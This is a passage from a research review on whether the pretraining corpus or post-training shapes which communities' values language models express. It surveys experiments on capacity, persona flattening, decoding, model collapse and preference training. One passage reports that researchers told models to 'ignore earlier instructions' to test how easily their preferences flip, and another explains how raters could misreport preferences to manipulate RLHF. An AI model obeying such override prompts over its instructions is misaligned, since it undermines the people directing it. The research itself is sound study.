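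Metadata did not make up for missing text. Mukherjee and colleagues trained further models on news from three continents and tested them on all four. Leaving out any continent made the models worse at predicting its news, with or without metadata. Leaving out America did the least harm, perhaps because its news overlaps more with the rest. Better records of sources therefore offer little to a community that crawlers never reach.

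### One global model or several regional ones

If one model can hold many outlooks, it should predict each region's text about as well as a model trained on that region alone. Mukherjee and colleagues trained separate models for Africa, America, Asia and Europe, each on as many tokens as the global model. Each regional model predicted news from its own continent better than news from other continents.

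The global model with metadata outperformed the one without it on every continent, and it nearly matched each regional model on that model's own region. On a test that combined all four continents, it outperformed every regional model. A single model therefore kept most of what distinguished the regions, at least for English-language news, with Europe represented only by Britain and Ireland.

The remaining gap has two possible causes. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the global model must fit four regional distributions with the same number of parameters that a regional model uses for one. The global model also trained on less text from each region. African news made up only about 15% of the articles available to it, while the African model trained on nothing else. If the gap comes from too little African text, more training could close it, but too few parameters would require a larger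 model or a separate African one.

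## The view that fitting the aggregate erases minorities

The global news model performed almost as well as the regional ones, but shortfalls like this may affect some communities more than others. Some researchers think the way a model fits its training text can erase a minority's outlook, even when the corpus includes that minority's writing. They argue that a model uses its limited capacity for common text, reproduces the majority's view when sources conflict, and rarely learns who wrote what. Its answers then appear on the web and become training text for later models.

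### Limited capacity

Learning how a small community differs from everyone else reduces a model's average loss only slightly. In the earlier example, 80% of the answers in community A's texts say that children must nurse their parents, compared with 10% in B's. A model that misses this difference will give both communities the average rate. This mistake adds about 0.10 to the average loss on such answers if B writes 10% of the corpus, but only about 0.001 if B writes 0.1%. In the second case, a model with limited capacity can usually lower its loss more by learning something else.

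In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how much models learn from a small dataset inside a large one. They wrote biographies of invented people, mixed them with educational web pages, and trained models on the mixture. They had the models complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". Models with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, and improved steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to a 30% share, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

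Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

Gu and colleagues explain the sudden jump by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who does best by choosing the items with the most value for their size. A model gets the lowest loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity. At first that is web text, because grammar and common phrases help on every page. Each further unit of capacity used for web text reduces the loss by less, until storing a biography reduces it more. All the biographies were equally common, so they became worth storing at about the same point.

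The argument also predicts how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it:

$$f_{min} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $f_{min}$ is the lowest frequency at which the model learns the fact, $M$ is the model's size, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from their measurements of the loss, and found 1.15 with the biographies. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times rarer. In tests of Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 on real facts, larger models had also learned about less popular subjects.

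The best reply to the argument from capacity is that larger models can learn rarer facts, because leading models are far larger than the ones in these experiments. If the relationship between size and rarity holds that far, a model with 410 billion parameters could learn facts nearly 3,000 times rarer than one with 410 million could.

A community's total share of the text also matters less than how often each fact appears. When Gu and colleagues discarded 44% of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, a 410-million-parameter model went from recalling almost nothing to recalling 40% of the original facts. In another experiment, biographies made up only 1% of the text, and models still learned about the people who appeared most often. A small community that returns to the same few themes may therefore influence a model more than a larger one that writes about many subjects.

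Nobody has measured such a threshold for a community's values, so applying these results to them is an inference. Values are probably easier to learn than invented birthplaces. A model can't work out a fictional person's birthplace from other information, but it can learn a community's respect for elders from thousands of documents, including other communities' writing about elders. But Gu and colleagues found the same sudden jump when models learned to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to isolated facts. Models are probably most likely to miss values that a community rarely writes about and shares with no other community.

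### Conflicting sources

Size doesn't help with some problems, such as a model's preference for certain writing styles. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, written in different styles. They trained a version of Llama 2 on both sets and checked which one it assigned a higher probability. With no preference, each style would score higher half the time. The newspaper version scored higher than the novel version 64% of the time and higher than the social media version 61% of the time. Correctly spelled text scored higher than misspelled text 60% of the time.

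Two Chinese models also favoured newspapers over social media. In the Pythia family of models, the preference grew with size, reaching 77% at 6.9 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues think models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus and give those kinds more weight. To test this, they attributed facts to invented newspapers and made one group of newspapers agree with most of the other biographies. The model then favoured that group even on people for whom it had no other evidence. They also reversed the model's preference for newspapers over novels by making the novels agree with the majority.

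If this carries over to communities, a minority could lose credibility on every subject because it disagrees with the majority on some. A model might discount what members write about their own history because their views on family are unusual. Members who write informally, or whose dialect looks like bad spelling, would be at a further disadvantage.

However, the evidence for that is thin. Most of the measured preferences are modest, and Li and colleagues tested them by giving pretrained models a small amount of artificial text. Birthplaces also differ from values, because a person has only one birthplace, while two communities can hold opposite views of filial duty and both describe their own view accurately. Learning to tell sources apart is also necessary for a model to represent them separately.

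A losing version may also survive in the model. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had contradictory entries, such as two different universities. They then followed each prediction through the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. In models trained on contradictions, predictions became more certain through the middle layers, as they did in models trained on only one version, and then less certain in the last few.

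Pham and colleagues next amplified the attention heads (components that move information between words) that favoured the version the model had not chosen. The model switched to that version in 84% to 99% of cases, so training had not erased it. With facts about real people and events, the model switched in only 48% to 78% of cases. The researchers tentatively conclude that separate circuits hold the competing facts and that the prompt determines which one the model gives.

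This fits the view that one model can hold many outlooks. But each contradictory pair had just one biography for each version, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model retains a version that is outnumbered a thousand to one.

### Text without authors

A model can also learn from a community's text without connecting it to the community. People seldom state their identity when they write, and outsiders wrote many of the pages that do name an identity. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that a model told to speak as a member of a group will therefore tend to produce what outsiders think of that group.

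The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered on behalf of a group they didn't belong to. In mid-2023, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open chatbots, collecting 100 answers for each identity. One question asked what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Others asked for political opinions or asked whether a message was offensive.

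For the question about life in America, each identity had 24 comparisons, one for each pairing of six similarity measures with four chatbots. The chatbots were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and 15 for White people. Judgments of offensive messages showed no such effect, because identity made little difference to the answers.

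The result for White people shows that majorities can be misportrayed too. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. By contrast, others often write about people with impaired vision. When prompted for their perspective on immigration, GPT-4 produced the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". How a group is portrayed seems to depend more on who mentions its identity, and why, than on the group's size.

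For nearly every group, the chatbots' answers also varied less than those of real members on almost every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. When answering as non-binary people, the chatbots often wrote that others ignored their pronouns. One real participant described the experience as "a bit complicated" and used both "he" and "they".

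Two remedies helped somewhat. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants, though it helped less with White identities. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, increased variety, but GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

No one seems to have fully repeated this study on newer models, but narrower tests suggest that flattening persists. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) repeated a survey experiment about affordable housing and found too little variation among simulated people of the same party and housing tenure. One model, Phi, showed almost none. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) reports that models use only one or two dimensions of a simulated person's identity,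 so a description with five details may work little better than one with two.

*Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) reports that models prompted with people's interviews predicted their questionnaire answers more accurately than models given only demographic details. This method may correct the portrayal of one person, but it requires interviewing that person first.

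### Whether the training loss causes flattening

Cross-entropy loss rewards a model for matching the spread of answers in its training text and penalises it for always predicting the majority's answer. Wang and colleagues misdescribe the loss as rewarding a model for producing the likelier text. They blame it for flattening, and so expect flattening to persist in newer models trained the same way.

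Cross-entropy penalizes blurring less, where a model confuses a small community with a large one. In the example of A and B, a model that missed the difference would predict that B's members say yes 73% of the time instead of 10%. That badly misrepresents B, but it makes B look more divided than it is, which is the opposite of flattening.

The sampling method doesn't explain the result either. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which each word is sampled with the probability the model assigns it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sampling word by word this way exactly reproduces the model's distribution over whole texts. The narrowness must therefore already have been in the chatbots' probabilities.

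Post-training is a more likely cause, since none of the four chatbots was a base model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) compared the open base model Olmo 3 with the chatbots built from it. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning, with 0 for identical answers. The average difference was 0.32 for the base model and 0.11 to 0.12 for two finished chatbots. On a set of prompts about contested values, one of these chatbots lost 78% of the base model's variety.

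Almost all of that chatbot's loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, which typically uses cross-entropy too. Its training answers came from two other models, so cross-entropy had apparently made it match a narrow set of answers, as it should. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this reading, finding that models can be too uniform or too varied and that supervised fine-tuning can bring both kinds closer to the variety of the target text.

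The drop in variety is not all harmful, because some of the base model's varied answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their results show that post-training narrows a model but don't show whether the base model had the right amount of variety.

Even a perfectly fitted base model could flatten a group's views if most of the group's writing doesn't identify its authors as members. Suppose women write 1,000 posts about immigration, and only 20 mention that the author is a woman. Those 20 probably discuss dangers that women face at borders. A model told to speak as a woman will draw on these posts and on outsiders' posts about women, and give little weight to the other 980. Its answers will be too uniform because the posts that mention the author's gender don't represent women's writing as a whole. A name works better as a cue because it can accompany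 everything a person writes.

Wang and colleagues' measurements show that the chatbots flattened people, but not that pretraining caused it. Asking a base model and a chatbot built from it the same questions, with both names and labels, would help separate the effects of post-training and weak cues.

### Always choosing the likeliest answer

A model can preserve a minority's view and still never output it. In the example of A and B, the model assigns yes a probability of 73% when there is no cue, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, produces yes every time.

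Temperature allows intermediate settings. At temperature $T$, the probability of answer $y$ becomes

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_z p(z)^{1/T}}$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's original probability and the sum covers all possible answers. Yes then comes up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.6 and 99% at 0.2. Another common setting, top-p, removes the least likely words altogether. With a top-p of 0.95, the model keeps the likeliest words until their combined probability reaches 95%, so an answer with a 4% chance never appears if the others make up the remaining 96%.

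*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effect of greedy decoding on models that turn crowd reviews into a ranking of options. For London, the models' combined scores took only 31 different values with greedy decoding, versus 175 with sampling. Greedy decoding left the ranking unchanged but widened the winner's lead from 0.037 to 0.061, making a close contest look more decisive than it was.

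Decoding changes nothing inside the model, which supports the view that models hold many outlooks. A developer can make the minority's answer appear more often by raising the temperature, and a user can make it the most likely answer by adding a cue. Sampling isn't clearly better for individual users, though. If a thousand people ask about an ailing father, about 270 will be told no. Together the answers reflect the disagreement, but each person gets only one, chosen partly by chance. A model that sets out both positions would serve them better.

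Changing the sampling temperature also can't undo narrowing caused by training. If post-training lowered the probability of "no" from 27% to 1%, sampling at temperature 1 will produce "no" 1% of the time.

### Model-written text on the web

When people publish what models write, narrow answers can enter the next training corpus. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl's archives and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text, up from almost none before 2022. The share has risen by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

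AI text is growing fastest on the sites with the fewest important links. In the least connected tier, which includes personal sites and local organisations, 27.5% of pages contain AI text, compared with 11.6% in the most connected tier. A small community's sites are likely to be in the lower tiers, but so are those of roofing contractors and hair salons, so the figure is weak evidence about the communities themselves.

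AI text also seems less varied. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled new English-language websites and classified about 35% of those published by mid-2025 as AI-written or AI-assisted. AI pages were a third more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, but both similarity scores were low (0.07 and 0.05, where identical pages score 1). The study found no significant loss of factual accuracy or stylistic variety as AI text spread.

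Neither estimate measures how many human views have disappeared. Someone who writes in a second language may use a chatbot to tidy up a post and still express their own community's values. Dolezal and colleagues point out that such help could bring more people into online discussion.

Model collapse is the gradual loss of rare content through training on model-written text. In the example of A and B, suppose a model samples its answers at a temperature of 0.6, and the next model trains only on those answers. The share of "no" answers falls from 27% to 16%, then to 6% and 1% in the next two generations. But if three-quarters of each new corpus is human text in which 27% of the answers are still "no", the share settles at about 23%. At roughly today's proportions of human and model-written text, then, this mechanism would weaken the minority view without eliminating it. The calculation assumes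 that people's own views don't shift towards what they read from models.

Experiments also suggest that human text makes a large difference. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping earlier data alongside new model output prevented complete collapse. It also cites evidence that feedback loops harm the representation of minority groups more than that of other groups.

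Bias can grow before a model's general abilities have clearly declined. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had written and measured the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions. When each biography began with a few words from a human-written one, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. When the model wrote whole biographies from examples, the score rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5, by which time its general knowledge had deteriorated badly. The experiment used one model with half a billion parameters and added no complete human-written biographies after the start, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

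The drift need not favour the majority. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-2 moved towards right-leaning news during repeated training, although it started with a politically balanced set of articles.

Jarvis and colleagues argue that model collapse would affect small and poor communities first. These communities have less human text to dilute the model-written text, and collecting more is expensive. AI also lowers the cost of writing most where people could least afford to produce text before, so the share of model-written text may grow faster in those communities' languages. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that naming a language in the prompt could protect it, and that the loss of rare content may level off if enough human text remains, but they doubt that small communities will have enough.

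The evidence so far counts against the idea that AI text is spreading faster outside English. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contain AI text, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English, and the gap is widening. This doesn't count against the claim about small languages, because large ones such as German and Japanese could account for most of the non-English pages.

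Developers who try to exclude model-written text, or to keep only the best of it, can also harm minorities. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied methods that keep whatever most resembles a trusted sample of real data. When that sample was incomplete, selection removed rare but genuine kinds of content and sped up the loss of variety. A developer whose trusted sample contains nothing by a small religious community could delete the community's pages along with the machine-written ones.

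## The view that training after the web corpus decides a model's values

Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training made Olmo's answers less varied. Some researchers think post-training also determines which outlook remains. On this view, pretraining gives a model many possible outlooks, and developers then choose among them. In the example of communities A and B, a base model without a cue answers yes 73% of the time because A wrote nine times as much of the corpus as B. If a developer then trains the model on a few thousand answers that all say no, it will probably say no to nearly everyone.

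Developers can steer this choice with example answers, human ratings of answers, and written principles. If the view is right, a community that dislikes how a model treats it would gain more from influencing post-training than from adding pages to the corpus.

### Written principles

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, meaning that a model should understand what matters to people and help them pursue it. OpenAI sets the outer limits, companies that build on its models direct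 their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and those companies.

These values concern how an assistant should act, and they don't rank family loyalty above independence or the reverse. That is partly deliberate. In *our approach to the model spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI explained that it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because doing so would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

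*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. A model that heeded this warning would probably help the user think about the ailing father, point out consequences they had missed, and leave the decision to them.

That approach still favours some communities over others. It treats caring for the father as the user's own choice, which suits people who plan their lives without regard to family obligations. Someone who thinks the duty isn't optional may feel that this already favours the opposing view. OpenAI's account of care includes attention to everyone affected and to relevant social norms. This gives the father's interests some weight, but someone has to judge whose norms are relevant.

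Different developers also write different principles. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The new Spec drops sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious". OpenAI counted these as style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks it should have kept them.

Principles affect a model only if the model learns them in training. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and said it is exploring new training methods. The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intends but weaker evidence of how its models behave.

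### Models and their makers' politics

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested whether finished models reflect their developers' outlooks. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official UN languages. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view the person.

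American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favorable mainly toward Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, gave especially progressive answers when prompted in French or Spanish.

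The comparison doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title. A Chinese company may both use more Chinese text in pretraining and choose different example answers, and comparing finished models can't separate the two effects. Buyl and colleagues list the selection of training data among the choices that could matter. They found that ratings varied with the language of the prompt, which fits the view that one model contains many outlooks. Their method may also miss some bias, since a model that treats praise for a leader as normal might rate its own flattering description as neutral.

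### How example answers change a model's opinions

To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers have to start from the same base model and vary only the later training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two popular sets of example answers. WildChat contains real people's conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers. During training, they repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. These stances are opinions, so the study measures values only indirectly.

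Each set of examples shifted the smallest Llama model's answers on immigration toward the stance most common in that set. About 72% of WildChat's examples on related topics were neutral, and training on WildChat raised the model's rate of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. The rate came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Of Alpaca's examples on related topics, 67% were supportive, and training on Alpaca raised the model's rate of supportive answers by 15 points and its neutral rate by only 1.

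Neither dataset's makers set out to teach views on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, the chatbot in its conversations, which tended to avoid taking sides. Developers choose the data, but the data can give a model an outlook that nobody examined, so it is too strong to say that developers choose the outlook.

### Why comparisons often change little

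After the example answers, the researchers trained the models on two widely used sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tried three methods:

- **PPO** uses a reward model and penalises drift from the earlier model.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) learns from the comparisons without a reward model, using the earlier model as a baseline.
- **SimPO** works like DPO without the baseline, and the pressure to change fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

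Bhatia and colleagues report that none of these methods changed the models' stances much. On abortion, for example, training on UltraFeedback raised the supportive rate by 5 to 11 points. But some of their other figures are too large to call "minimal". On climate change, PPO raised the supportive rate by 20 points and SimPO by 27, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

The researchers attribute the small changes to the fact that the two answers in a typical pair take the same side. The answers differ in length, tone or style, so a rater who picks one reveals little about their own values. To test this explanation, the team had a model write 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the supportive rate on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. When the opposing answers were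 preferred, DPO shifted the trained model only partway toward opposition, because it had rarely given such answers before. PPO still changed almost nothing, apparently because of its penalty for drift, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

Training on raters' comparisons can change a model's opinions if the paired answers express different opinions and the training method lets the model move away from its starting point. With ordinary datasets, raters may have less influence than whoever wrote the example answers.

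### Mixing two groups' opinions in known proportions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested what happens when the training data contains disagreement. They used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

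For half of the questions in each comparison, the team wrote 25 rewordings per question and used them for training. They built 11 versions of each training set, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They used these sets to train the base models of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Every model went through supervised fine-tuning. Some stopped there, while others went on to DPO, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), or both in either order, making five training paths. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, and the training program makes those that score above the set's average more likely. Here, the program picked one group at random, in the chosen proportion, and an answer scored well if it matched that group's answer.

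The researchers then calculated an agreement score:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1(p)}{n_1(p)+n_2(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the first group's share of the training examples, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the most common answer in the first and second group, respectively. If 70% of the examples are Democratic and the model's answer matches the Democrats' answer on 85% of the questions, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

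The table averages the published results over the three models and three pairs of groups. A positive number means the model exaggerated the imbalance in its training data. A model that always sided with whichever group had more examples would score 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
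| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On the covered questions, all five paths amplified the majority on average, and only one of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups reduced it. On questions the training hadn't covered, models also moved towards the group with more examples, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data. Most of that movement occurred as the mixture went from 30% to 70%.

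The amplification could appear even if training didn't distort the proportions, because the score counts only the model's most likely answer, as greedy decoding does. A model that learned a 70/30 split perfectly would have an agreement score of 100%.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and still found amplification, though less. But their second measure has a similar weakness, because it compares the model with each group's real answers, and those were often close. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an answer. A model that gives that answer a 70% probability, exactly as its training examples did, would count as agreeing completely with the Democrats.

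DPO does seem to make a model more one-sided. The researchers measured confidence on a scale from 0, where all options are equally likely, to 1, where the model is certain. After training on examples split evenly between the two groups' answers, confidence was below 0.25 with fine-tuning alone and about 0.7 or higher on the three paths that included DPO. The models trained with DPO had mostly settled on one group's answer to each question.

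When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, amplification largely disappeared and their agreement scores roughly matched the training mixture. This may be because the reasoning commits a model to one side, and the side varies from question to question. The models learned this reasoning partly from text that GPT-5.4 wrote to justify answers it was given, so the result may not hold for models that learn to reason in other ways.

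The experiment shows that a small amount of post-training can push a model towards either group. It can't show how strongly the effects of the web corpus opposed that push, because the base models had no measurable opinions at the start. They chose whichever option came first at least 94.9% of the time. The results for questions that post-training didn't cover suggest that the corpus matters too. A model that learns Democrats' answers on some subjects and then gives more of their answers on others must have learned which opinions go together, most likely during pretraining.

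### Undoing a preference and passing it on

A developer who finds that a model favours one group may want to retrain it. Liu and colleagues made 11 versions of each base model, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and then trained each version further with each mixture.

A second round of fine-tuning brought every model, whatever its starting preference, to equal agreement with both parties, using a mixture of between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO kept more of the old preference. Evenly split examples left models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of examples from the other party to reach balance. After DPO followed by GRPO, 17 of the 33 starting models couldn't reach balance at any mixture, compared with 10 of 33 after the reverse order.

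No method is obviously best. Fine-tuning gives a developer the most control over a model's preferences but strongly amplifies imbalances. DPO followed by GRPO amplifies them least but leaves old preferences hardest to remove.

Two models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers, which a survey of the finished models wouldn't reveal. The team told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages that ended up favouring Democrats, 39% of the relevant answers flipped if the first stage had been neutral, compared with 14% if it had already favoured Democrats.

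Preferences can also spread from one model to another. Developers often save effort by having a large "teacher" model answer questions and training a smaller "student" on the answers. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama teachers with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions each from tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. None of the tests surveyed opinions, but students of the two teachers still differed in the expected direction for every training path, pair of groups, student model and test.

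A developer that trains on another company's mathematics answers could therefore also import that company's choices about values. This counts more against the idea that developers choose a model's values deliberately than the WildChat result does, because reading the examples for political content wouldn't reveal the problem.

### What one score does to raters who disagree

Reward models raise a separate difficulty, since they have to turn many people's comparisons into one score for each answer. The usual method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the gap between their scores, $u(a)$ and $u(b)$:

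$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The training program finds the scores that best fit the comparisons. It usually has no record of who made each comparison, so it treats a disagreement between two communities the same as one person's inconsistency.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for each rival it beats on each ballot. In their version, an answer's count is

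$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. Real datasets satisfy these conditions only roughly.

Suppose raters see three answers to the question about the ailing father. "Duty" tells the user to take him in, "Both" sets out the arguments on each side, and "Freedom" tells the user to put their own life first. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank them Duty, Both, Freedom, and the other 40% rank them Both, Freedom, Duty. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

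| | Over Duty | Over Both | Over Freedom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Freedom | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Dividing the totals by three gives the Borda counts and doesn't change the order. The Both answer beats the Duty answer by 1.4 to 1.2, although 60% of raters prefer Duty. A model trained to maximise the score would therefore learn to set out both sides. This shows that a reward model can score another answer above the one most raters prefer, even when it learns from everyone's comparisons equally. The result isn't obviously unfair, since 40% of raters put Duty last and nobody puts Both last.

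The result also depends on which other answers raters see. Without Freedom, which nobody ranks first, Duty beats Both by 0.6 to 0.4. Whoever writes the candidate answers can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretend to prefer Freedom to Both, the totals become 1.2 for Duty, 1.0 for Freedom and 0.8 for Both, so Duty, their favourite, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive makes training on human feedback vulnerable to manipulation, although raters would need to guess what others will choose.

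Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. In an example from the paper, a chatbot advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

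Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Developers could take a wide range as a sign that something missing from the data, such as the rater's income or community, may be affecting the ratings, but they couldn't tell from it which community should prevail.

### When every candidate answer has the same outlook

Raters can express their values only if the answers they compare reflect different values. If all the candidate answers about the father tell the user to protect their own wellbeing, a rater who believes in filial duty has to choose the least objectionable one, and the reward model is trained on that choice as if it were approval.

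For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations, and picked one of four answers to each. One was a standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers selected the other three to express a value, its opposite and a balance of the two. Most of the requests concerned Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression. The researchers then had 21 leading models write their own answers to the same requests, and used GPT-4o to judge which values those answers favoured.

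In all five countries, people's choices covered a wide range. When answering in English, all 21 models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

The difference in variety is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A person's score on one dimension is based on only about seven choices, or fewer if they picked the Llama answer, which the main analysis leaves out. Each model answered all the requests. Chance alone would therefore make people's scores more spread out than the models', but it wouldn't explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

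Developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling a model several times. Sets of four samples included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since more varied wording can still express the same values. Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards each end of the two dimensions, using requests from the international PRISM dataset. Four methods, including supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, all worked poorly with ordinary candidate answers, even when these came from 21 different models.

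To fix this, the researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. All four methods then learned each kind of value better, and one model sampled this way was more useful than 21 models sampled in the ordinary way. The researchers used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

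The models could write traditional answers as soon as someone asked for variety, which is some of the best evidence that the corpus supplies more outlooks than a finished chatbot normally shows. But it was GPT-4o that labelled answers as traditional. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80% to 91% of the time, which doesn't show that people with traditional values would recognise those answers as their own.

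## Does the make-up of the corpus change what a model says?

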